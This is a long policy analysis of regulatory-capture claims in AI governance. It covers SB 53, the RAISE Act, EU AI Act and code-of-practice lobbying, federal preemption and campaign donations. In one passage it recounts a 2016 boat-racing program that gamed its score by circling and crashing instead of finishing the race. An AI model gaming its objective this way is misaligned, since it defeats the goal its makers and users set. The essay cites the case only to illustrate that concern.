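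Anthropic may have influenced the bill's content less directly. It wrote in its letter that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and it had proposed its own transparency framework as a model for federal law. A rule modelled on a leading company's practices can favour that company. But as Anthropic noted in the letter, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, so the bill gave Anthropic no obvious advantage over its main competitors.

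New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That was seven months before Sacks's post and six months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

Sacks's "frenzy" also included many laws that had little to do with frontier models. Legislators have their own reasons to care about, for example, chatbots that talk to children. California alone enacted more than a dozen AI laws in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). ZwillGen (2025) noted that other states were working on laws about companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions.

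Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that Anthropic was single-handedly causing states to act. The company did spend $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. It also opposed a federal proposal to block state AI regulation for ten years. That opposition is probably the best support for Sacks's claim, since the proposal would have stopped even state laws Anthropic had no part in, but keeping states free to legislate is different from causing them to do it.

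Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused AI safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California. This related charge fits the record better, since safety groups did sponsor SB 53 and New York did replace much of the RAISE Act's text with California's. Carpenter and Moss accept that an activist group could distort regulation as an industry can. But Krishnan would still have to show that the groups moved the law away from the public interest, because openly sponsoring a bill and winning a majority for it is ordinary advocacy.

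### Do the laws hurt start-ups?

Most AI start-ups build products on models that other companies have trained, so neither law's developer duties apply to them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model isn't a frontier developer under the New York law. California's definition is nearly identical.

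A start-up that trains its own frontier model has only light duties. It can include the required report in the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model. The penalty clauses in both states do not cover it, although in California its safety staff could sue it for retaliation. A start-up that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model might also count as a frontier developer, but with revenue below $500 million it would have only the same light duties.

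The full rules apply to a developer from the year after its revenue passes $500 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company at that threshold. The bill's opponents called this excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes. A company that made many errors could face several penalties, but they seem unlikely to deter anyone from entering the market.

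Some of SB 53's opponents wanted it to cover more small companies. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told Wiener that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful model, and quoted the governor's expert group, which had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Their argument is serious because revenue is a poor guide to who can build a dangerous model. But Anthropic praised the exemption for smaller companies, which we would not expect from a company trying to burden them.

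Sacks had a stronger complaint about what he called a "patchwork" of state laws. A developer covered in both California and New York has to meet two reporting deadlines and deal with two agencies. A small company selling a chatbot or a hiring tool may have to follow other laws in other states, some of which may not exempt small companies. Those laws could well hurt start-ups. But Sacks blamed Anthropic for the damage, and the frontier law that Anthropic endorsed mostly spares start-ups.

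The charge that the laws are too weak deserves more attention than it got in October 2025. A company breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework, but the law sets no minimum standard for what the company must commit to in it. A cautious company that makes detailed commitments therefore runs a greater legal risk than one that commits to little. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which may reduce this problem.

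The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, and its allies called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could live with the law, and Meta called it a step in the right direction. Their reactions suggest that the law places little burden on large developers, but don't show that those developers shaped it. Even a modest requirement can be worth having if it stops companies from abandoning their voluntary practices.

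### Is the fear sincere?

"Fear-mongering" suggests that Anthropic's leaders exaggerate the danger for gain. Clark's essay contains some evidence against this. He recalled that in December 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, published a post about a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to score more points by going in circles, hitting walls and catching fire than it would have by finishing the race. Anthropic didn't yet exist and there was no AI law to influence, but they already saw this as a small example of the problem that worried Clark in 2025, that a system may pursue its goal in ways its makers didn't want.

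Drawing on years of covering companies, Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also reported that Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agreed that Anthropic's employees were genuinely concerned but thought the company was hypocritical. Shapira argued that Anthropic benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve, and that its own work building AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

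Sincere fear is compatible with both Shapira's criticism and a commercial motive. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic said that without the law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete, and that the bill would create "a level playing field". A company that spends money on safety gains if its competitors have to spend it too. This is an ordinary business reason to support a rule, and Anthropic stated it openly. It is also a public-interest reason, provided the safety work is worth its cost.

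Anthropic's claim in the letter that the bill implemented the expert group's principle of "trust but verify" is less convincing, because legislators had just removed the audits, its main means of verification. Anthropic may have thought disclosure and whistleblower protections were enough, or it may have settled for what could pass. Either way, the bill it praised would let the public check less than the earlier version would have.

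### Capture without intent

By 2026 Sacks had changed his argument. On the 27 March episode of the *All-In* podcast, he said that Anthropic might have acted for ideological reasons rather than to keep out competitors, according to a 3 April report by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media watchdog. He still called the result regulatory capture, arguing that it helped the big companies and protected them from newcomers.

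The revised charge no longer requires Anthropic to be insincere, so it loses much of what made the original an accusation. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires an industry to have knowingly acted to turn regulation away from the public interest. Under Sacks's revised definition, a rule counts as capture if it helps large companies and makes entry harder, whatever its supporters wanted. That would include Peltzman's example, the tests that new drugs must pass, and many rules on bank capital. Anyone who wanted to keep those rules would have to defend "capture", and calling a rule capture would no longer imply that anything had gone wrong.

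This is close to Stigler's old method of inferring intentions from effects, except that Sacks no longer claims to know the intentions. The advantage of this change is that nobody has to guess at Amodei's private thoughts. A start-up that can't enter a market is just as badly off if the people who kept it out meant well. But Sacks then has to establish the effects without using motive to fill gaps in the evidence, and weigh them against whatever safety the rule provides.

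The rules he was criticising had also changed, from state laws, for which he blamed Anthropic in October, to a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", which he objected to in March. Under that regime, companies would need approval to release a model or sell advanced chips abroad. Waiting for permission can hurt an entrant more than publishing a report does, so his argument about moats is stronger here. That doesn't support his earlier claim about SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither makes a company wait for approval.

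### Liability, disclosure and chips

Conservative writers have made other complaints. In the Washington Examiner's *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, accused Anthropic of trying to "pull the ladder up" by supporting new liability costs, disclosure laws and bans on chip exports. MRC Free Speech America objected to Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials and its $20 million donation to a political committee that favours AI restrictions.

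Liability could become a barrier to entry if small developers had to buy insurance that only large ones could afford. Decker doesn't name a bill that would do this. The RAISE Act expressly creates no private right to sue over violations, and only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. The disclosure duties in both laws fall mainly on companies of Anthropic's size.

Anthropic has also asked for strict export controls on chips. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, for instance, presents them as necessary for American leadership in AI. Controls on sales to China make it harder for Chinese developers to train models, and some of those developers compete with Anthropic by giving their models away. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in the controls, whatever it believes about national security. But the controls don't prevent American start-ups from buying chips,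 and may help them if more chips are left for American buyers. The companies that lose sales are mostly chipmakers, which supply AI developers more than they compete with them.

Decker also feared that officials and technology insiders would build left-wing views into AI systems, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets rules for a model's political content.

### Sacks's own interests

Sacks kept a connection to his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, while he advised the White House. Gizmodo argued that this made his warning about capture seem insincere. Sacks and Craft said they had sold large parts of their AI and cryptocurrency investments. But in July 2025 Craft invested in Vultron, a start-up that makes AI tools for federal contractors, and the announcement described Craft as "co-founded by White House AI adviser David Sacks". In September Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Sacks whether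 he had worked more than the 130 days a year that his status as a special government employee allowed.

These facts justify scrutiny of Sacks's conduct in office. An investor who helps set policy for the industry he invests in doesn't need to lobby the government. If Sacks shaped policy to benefit his investments, that would be closer to the usual idea of capture than anything he alleged about Anthropic. Gizmodo doesn't identify a decision he shaped in this way. Vultron would presumably benefit from more government spending on AI, but it isn't clear how it would have gained from the defeat of SB 53.

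Sacks's financial interests also don't make his claims about Anthropic false. Hoffman had money in Anthropic and Musk ran a competitor, so disqualifying everyone with a financial stake would exclude most participants in the dispute. Sacks's claim about the origin of the state bills is wrong because of who wrote and sponsored them, not because of his investments.

Unlike the others, Sacks held an official position. A Bloomberg report suggested that his criticism had led to federal scrutiny of Anthropic. He denied it and pointed out that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use.

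### Costs and enforcement by late 2026

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, so by December large developers had worked under it for less than a year. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so any account of its effects written before then is a forecast.

The best official cost figures are for the government's own costs. California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, mostly on eight staff. In New York, large developers will pay for the new office. If it cost $2 million a year and five companies shared the bill equally, each would pay $400,000. An agency that depends on an industry for its budget may become too friendly with it, but compulsory payments give the companies less leverage than voluntary ones would.

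Neither law requires developers to disclose what they spend on compliance. For a company that already publishes a safety framework and tests its models, the extra cost is probably small compared with the cost of training them, though legal review and quarterly reporting will add some expense.

Under SB 53, the attorney general has to go to court to collect a penalty, so a contested case would leave a public record. But incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services has to publish yearly information about incidents, but without naming the companies. New York's equivalent reports begin a year later. Outsiders may therefore learn how many incidents the states reviewed, but not whether officials were lenient with a particular developer.

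California's Department of Technology must also recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It must consider the views of the industry, academics and the open-source community. If Anthropic or another large company wanted to use SB 53 against smaller competitors, it could ask the department to recommend a lower revenue threshold. That request would be much better evidence of entry-barrier capture than Clark's essay.

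## The European AI Act and its code of practice

In Europe, critics mostly make the opposite charge, that AI companies weakened the European Union's AI Act, which would be corrosive capture. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in EU policy, argues that large technology companies used privileged access to escape rules on their most important models. The evidence includes lobbying papers and minutes that campaigners and journalists obtained through freedom-of-information requests, so we know unusually well what the companies wanted.

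### What the Act and the code require

The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI. The proposal banned a few practices and put duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Parliament and the member states' governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

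Under the final Act, published in July 2024, most developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the developer generally must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure the model. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have two more years to comply for models that were already on the market.

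The code of practice turns these broad duties into specific steps, in three parts covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and Crowell's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* notes that following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. But a company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods meet the Act's requirements, which takes more work.

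### OpenAI and the high-risk label

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, three OpenAI employees told Commission officials they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September the company sent officials a seven-page paper, which Perrigo (2023) made public in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT.

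OpenAI wanted legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It said requiring such content to be labeled would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in hiring and education, such as drafting exam questions for a person to review. Finally, it wanted to be able to update a system quickly for safety without a long official assessment.

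The version that Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It created a separate category for "foundation models", with fewer duties than high-risk systems, and OpenAI said it had supported this category. Legislators had also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

The result closely matches OpenAI's request, but Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the same thing, so OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate. Some legislators also disliked the high-risk label on the merits. Axel Voss, a conservative member, said it would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". He had a point, since a program that drafts a job description can do less damage than one that rejects applicants.

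Daniel Leufer of the advocacy group Access Now made a better criticism. OpenAI's paper described the company's safety measures as industry-leading, and he complained that OpenAI refused when anyone proposed making such measures a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at policymakers' request and that the law had changed a lot since.

Eight months after sending the paper, Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for future AI models. This request conflicts less with the paper than it appears to, because the paper was about GPT-3. But neither position would have put heavy duties on the products OpenAI was selling at the time.

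### Meetings, papers and the most capable models

Corporate Europe Observatory found that, by October 2023, members of the European Parliament had recorded 277 meetings about AI that year. Two-thirds were with companies and trade associations, and about a tenth with civil society. Of 97 such meetings held by senior Commission officials, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes.

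These figures show unequal access, but they are a poor measure of influence. Parliament's busiest month for lobbying meetings was March 2023, when its lead negotiators proposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Companies lobby hardest when they have the most to lose, so a count of meetings partly measures how much a proposal threatened them.

The companies' papers are more informative. Microsoft asked legislators to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that weren't on the market. The request about experts is the most worrying, because it would have let developers check their own work. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its preferred wording beside the three institutions' drafts.

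In October 2023 negotiators considered a special tier for "very capable" models, with outside audits. The Future Society estimated that about ten companies would fall into it. Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier, while Microsoft argued that the Act should cover only the most capable models. Microsoft's position is the opposite of what the entry-barrier theory predicts, because it would have exempted most newcomers but still regulated OpenAI, Microsoft's partner.

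### Mistral and Cédric O

Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) attributes the decisive lobbying to two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Former Google and Meta employees founded Mistral in spring 2023. It raised €105 million within about a month and soon met the head of the Commission's digital policy department, although it had only about 20 staff.

Mistral's best-connected adviser was Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes him as in charge of EU relations at the company's new Brussels lobbying office. While in government in 2022, O had said "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from America. In 2023 he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies criticised the Act, and he wrote that the Act's provisions on foundation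 models would in effect prohibit European ones.

O also had money at stake. Corporate Europe Observatory says that France's transparency authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues or own shares in technology companies, and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. The Observatory doesn't say the authority found a breach. His shares could explain his change of view, but the proposal had also changed. Parliament's 2023 text included separate duties for foundation models, which the Commission's original text did not.

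President Macron hosted Mistral and another start-up, Dust, for dinner. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. His account is better evidence of influence than a count of meetings, although he didn't say which announcement he meant.

Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November. In its lobbying papers, the company argued that the law should regulate applications of AI but not the models themselves, and the German government adopted this argument. France, Germany and Italy then reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting.

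Negotiators reached a deal in December after 36 hours of talks. It removed most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights, and limited the heaviest of the remaining duties to models above the computation threshold. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable".

Whether this was a shift away from the public interest depends on which earlier text the law is compared with. It was closer to the industry's position than Parliament's text, which an elected majority had approved, but stricter than the Commission's 2021 proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory treats Parliament's text as the public interest, but the French and German governments also answer to voters, and they may have wanted a European AI industry for their own reasons. The campaigners have good evidence that the start-ups influenced policy, but less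 evidence that the deleted duties were worth keeping.

### The challenger's defence

The companies that signed the open letter said the rules would impose "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" and widen Europe's productivity gap with America. This is the fixed-cost argument again, made by companies that wanted to compete with American incumbents. It had some merit as an objection to Parliament's text, which gave a foundation-model developer with 20 employees the same duties as Google.

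Researchers at Stanford found that existing developers largely failed to meet Parliament's proposed requirements. Many of the failures were in disclosure, such as not reporting how much energy a model used or whether its training data was under copyright. The industry could take the finding as proof that the rules were unworkable, but a company can fix some of these failures by publishing what it already knows.

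Mistral could therefore compete with Google for customers while both companies lobbied against the same clause. A lighter rule suited Mistral and the large firms, as Carpenter and Moss would expect.

However, Mistral's argument justified only an exemption for small developers, with strict duties kept for OpenAI and Google. Negotiators were already discussing such a tier in October, but France, Germany and Italy reportedly opposed rules for developers of any size. The final threshold did favour Mistral for a while. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory said that OpenAI's GPT-4 was the only model above it. Mistral may have opposed even a threshold because it expected its own models to exceed it.

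In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied against the rules, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that lobbying by the large American companies had declined towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft.

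The timing embarrassed a company that had presented itself as Europe's alternative to American technology. But Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, and Microsoft would have benefited from Mistral's lobbying without paying for it. To show that Mistral was a front for Microsoft, critics would need evidence that Microsoft directed or rewarded the lobbying.

By January 2025, Mistral was the only European start-up that could still plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Mistral's secret powerbroker keeps Europe's AI hopes alive* (2025). Others in Germany and Britain had struggled or stopped making major models. The Act's duties on models were not yet in force, so compliance costs can't have been the main cause of these troubles, although fear of future rules might have put off some investors. Nemitz and Oueslati's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code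 of Practice* (2025) reports that Mensch said that year Europe's key problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, rather than regulation.

### How the code changed between drafts

Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission began drafting the code in September 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants commented. Google complained to the Commission that other groups heavily outnumbered the model developers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, replied that developers had more access. The drafting chairs held dedicated workshops for developers, while other participants had to submit questions in advance and couldn't unmute themselves in meetings. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft.

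The investigation compared the second draft, of December 2024, with the third, of March 2025.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | An optional risk "for potential consideration" |
| Data sets from third parties | Copyright due diligence | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Uses that infringe copyright | Prohibited | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output |

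Before the change on discrimination, Google and Microsoft had both asked for it in identical wording, and the change closely matched their request. They may have worked together or copied a text from a trade association.

The companies argued that the code went beyond the Act. On discrimination, the Act partly supports each side. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, which supports the second draft. But the risk must also be specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The drafters could have accepted this legal argument without wanting to please Google. On copyright, the companies faced other organised businesses. A coalition of rights-holders lobbied against the third draft, according to *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by STM, a publishers' association.

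The companies' main leverage was that they could refuse to sign. Meta announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, months before the text was final. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies, so its drafters had to concede enough to get their signatures. Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati say that the Commission later gave a few leading American companies exclusive access to the latest version. They argue that the Commission could have adopted a stricter code without the companies' signatures. If so, the companies had this leverage partly because the Commission chose to measure success by who signed.

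The US government also put pressure on the Commission, sending it a letter opposing the code, Euronews (2025) reported. The Commission had itself promised to cut red tape after a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. It is hard to say how much of the weakening was due to the companies, the US government or the Commission's own change of priorities.

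Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners also complained to the European Ombudsman about consultants who helped organise the drafting. The lead firm, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said such ties could be a problem but weren't automatically a conflict of interest. According to insiders, the consultants mostly prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised comments. A biased summary could matter, but the investigation doesn't identify one.

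The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. The investigation came out in April, so its comparison shows that the third draft was weaker than the second, but not how much the experts changed afterwards.

### Simplification and delay

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, as part of a wider programme to simplify EU rules. The amendments became law in July 2026. Duties on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, due to begin in August 2026, will now begin in December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. From December 2026, the law also bans AI systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, so the duties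 on general-purpose models remained.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* compared the Commission's proposals, which also covered data protection, with the positions of large technology companies and their associations. The groups concluded that the companies had greatly influenced them. As with Kolko's comparisons, a match can mean either that the companies persuaded the Commission or that both wanted the same thing.

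The delay also had a practical reason. The Commission had asked European standards bodies for technical standards showing companies how to comply with the high-risk rules. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

Industry had a large role in that work as well. Only 9% of the members of the responsible committee came from civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). It would be a clear case of corrosive capture if company representatives had slowed the committee to postpone the law, but the committee's membership doesn't show that anyone delayed it on purpose. Slow progress is common when many organisations have to agree on technical details.

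Other critics think the amendments did too little for companies. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delayed the requirements. The delay may have served neither companies nor the public well, since it postponed protection for the public without making the eventual rules much simpler.

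### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to study these tactics systematically. Seven experts met every week for ten months to discuss news reports and earlier research, including work on tobacco, oil and drug companies. They produced a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

- direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations
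- conflicting involvement, such as officials who move into industry jobs
- market influence, such as setting technical standards through a consortium
- elusion of law, such as ignoring or misreading existing rules
- influence on knowledge and public debate, such as funding research or playing down risks

The researchers then applied the list to 100 news articles. They validated it on 25 drawn at random from a collection the experts had made. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods around the AI Act negotiations and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the validation articles and 170 in the Reuters reports. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

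They also judged that 49 of the articles contained narratives that attempted to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of all articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15%. Appeals to the national interest came third and competitiveness fourth, at 12%.

The choice of articles greatly affected the results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The researchers narrowed down the Reuters articles by searching for headlines containing words such as "openai", "google", "musk" and "regulat*". Such articles are likely to describe companies trying to influence rules, so the 249 instances can't show how common capture is in AI policy generally.

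Assigning the categories also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and in 35 of the 100 they identified none of the same mechanisms before discussing their answers. They then agreed on final labels, which removed mistakes but doesn't show that another team would reach the same labels.

Birhane and colleagues say that they don't try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results can't show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. Zeerak Talat, one of the researchers, was also careful about causes in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of 'Big Tobacco and Big Pharma'* (2026). The paper's conclusion, less cautiously, describes the breadth and depth of regulatory capture and calls for policymakers to treat the industry's power as an emergency. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, many of the 249 instances are at most attempts at capture, and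 some aren't even attempts. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, has bent the law towards its interests only if officials change the rule or decline to enforce it.

The researchers also assume part of what they need to show when they count "regulation stifles innovation" as a narrative that justifies capture. The claim is sometimes true, as the fall in new apps after the GDPR suggests, and whether it holds for a particular rule is an empirical question. If the rule does more harm than good, the person making the claim may be defending the public interest. The researchers could reply that tobacco and oil companies used similar arguments, so it is useful to know where such arguments appear. That is a good reason to investigate an argument, but the researchers apply the label before anyone has investigated. If the Commission acted on Raposo's criticism of the Act, they could record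 this under their scheme as a government "adopting industry framing".

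## Federal preemption, campaign money and control of model releases

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and since 2025 federal policymakers have argued over whether to stop states from enforcing their own. Overriding state law with federal law is called preemption. Progressive groups described it as a gift to the technology companies that had lobbied for it. The libertarian magazine Reason made almost the opposite accusation against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposed preemption.

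### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt at preemption was a clause in President Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill that would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decisions (R Street Institute, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*). Senate rules allow only budgetary matters in such a bill, so Senate Republicans rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called the measure the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. David Sacks supported it from the White House.

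Amodei criticized the clause in the New York Times that June. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, he accepted that a patchwork of state laws could be burdensome or make it harder for America to compete with China, but he called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" when AI was advancing so fast. He wanted the White House and Congress to write a national transparency standard, and thought narrow state laws should fill the gap until they did.

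Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* replied that if Amodei got his way, "Anthropic would face less competition". The article didn't explain how a transparency rule would stop a competitor, but it quoted a better argument from Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute. He pointed out that the leading state proposals went far beyond transparency, with audits, assessments of algorithms and sometimes criminal penalties. By defending the states' freedom to legislate, Amodei was also defending much stricter laws than the one he described.

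That is a good objection to Amodei's policy, but it is weak evidence about his motive. Heavy state laws would also have bound Anthropic, which was much smaller than Microsoft or Meta. If state regulation protected the largest companies, those two should have opposed the moratorium. They may simply have wanted lower compliance costs.

The two sides disagreed less than the accusation suggests. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, whom Reason quoted against Amodei, said that national transparency regulation was "absolutely the way to go". Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 and was now at the advocacy group Encode, said in TechCrunch's *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* that he would welcome a strong federal safety law that preempted the states. They mainly disagreed about what should happen if Congress passed nothing. The moratorium would have blocked the state laws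 immediately without replacing them with a federal standard.

The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed to a five-year compromise but abandoned it. She said the clause could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. She wanted Congress to pass its own laws on children's safety and privacy before blocking state laws.

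### The December order

On 11 December 2025 Trump pursued the same aim without Congress, through an executive order. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some of the remaining broadband money from states with such laws. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.

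The American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025) noted that an executive order can't repeal a state law. A state could keep its law unless a court struck it down, but the state risked a long lawsuit and the loss of federal money.

The order's main economic argument was that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Twenty state laws that each cost a firm $100,000 a year would match the $2 million in the worked example. But the order also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might unconstitutionally compel developers to disclose information, whether or not those laws burdened small firms. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require disclosures but mostly spare start-ups, so an order meant only to protect start-ups could have left such laws alone.

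The order instructed Sacks and another adviser to draft a federal law that would leave certain state rules in place, including those on child safety. These exceptions applied to the draft law but not to the task force's lawsuits.

Critics treated the order as a payoff. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, called it the "Trump-Sacks executive order". Public Citizen's *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies’ Christmas Wish* described it as a reward to the president's friends and donors. Economic Security California Action, which published *Trump’s Executive Order Hands AI’s Future to Big Tech Billionaires* (2025), had co-sponsored SB 53 and so had an interest in protecting that law.

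Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) offered a reason to expect capture. If states can't regulate AI, companies can still lobby Washington, but state representatives can no longer act for their voters. This is persuasive if companies have more influence in Washington than in state capitals, but the cuts to SB 53 suggest they have plenty in both.

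There is good evidence that the industry sought the December order. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reported that the order followed months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, and by Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks championed the order, which gave the holder of his post a say in which state laws to challenge. Earlier complaints about his investments had not identified a decision he shaped. He did shape this one, although nobody has shown that a particular investment of his gained from it.

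It is harder to show that the order moved policy away from the public interest. If the public interest is what democratic majorities choose, the order went against it, because 99 senators had refused to block state AI laws. But they were voting on one clause of a tax bill, and Blackburn objected to the clause's timing more than to preemption itself. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, warned that state laws could overwhelm a young industry, and he may have believed it. The case for corrosive capture is still stronger than Sacks's case against Anthropic, because the companies asked for preemption and the president then tried to deliver it.

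Large companies took opposite sides on federal preemption. Amodei opposed it and Google supported it. If both positions are evidence of capture, then any decision Washington made would have counted as capture. Anyone who alleges capture has to explain which outcome would have served the public, and why.

In June 2026 the White House tried to meet objections like Blackburn's. It offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act and other online safety measures if Congress would block state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. By November the administration had no preemption law, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, expected the incoming Congress to want heavier regulation that Trump might veto.

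### What the campaign money shows

Both sides also put money into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light regulation, had raised more than $100 million by June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* lists Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investor Joe Lonsdale among the donors. Anthropic gave Public First Action, a group on the other side, $20 million, about 22 times what the company had spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025.

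These alliances are hard to sort into incumbents and challengers. Lonsdale has warned of an AI oligopoly, yet he gave money to the same network as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By September OpenAI was also working on state laws. Stan (2026) pointed out in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's top strategist called this state-by-state route "reverse federalism" while Brockman was helping to fund a campaign for preemption. A company that wants one set of rules could reasonably try both routes, but so could a company looking for the legislature that will demand the least of it.

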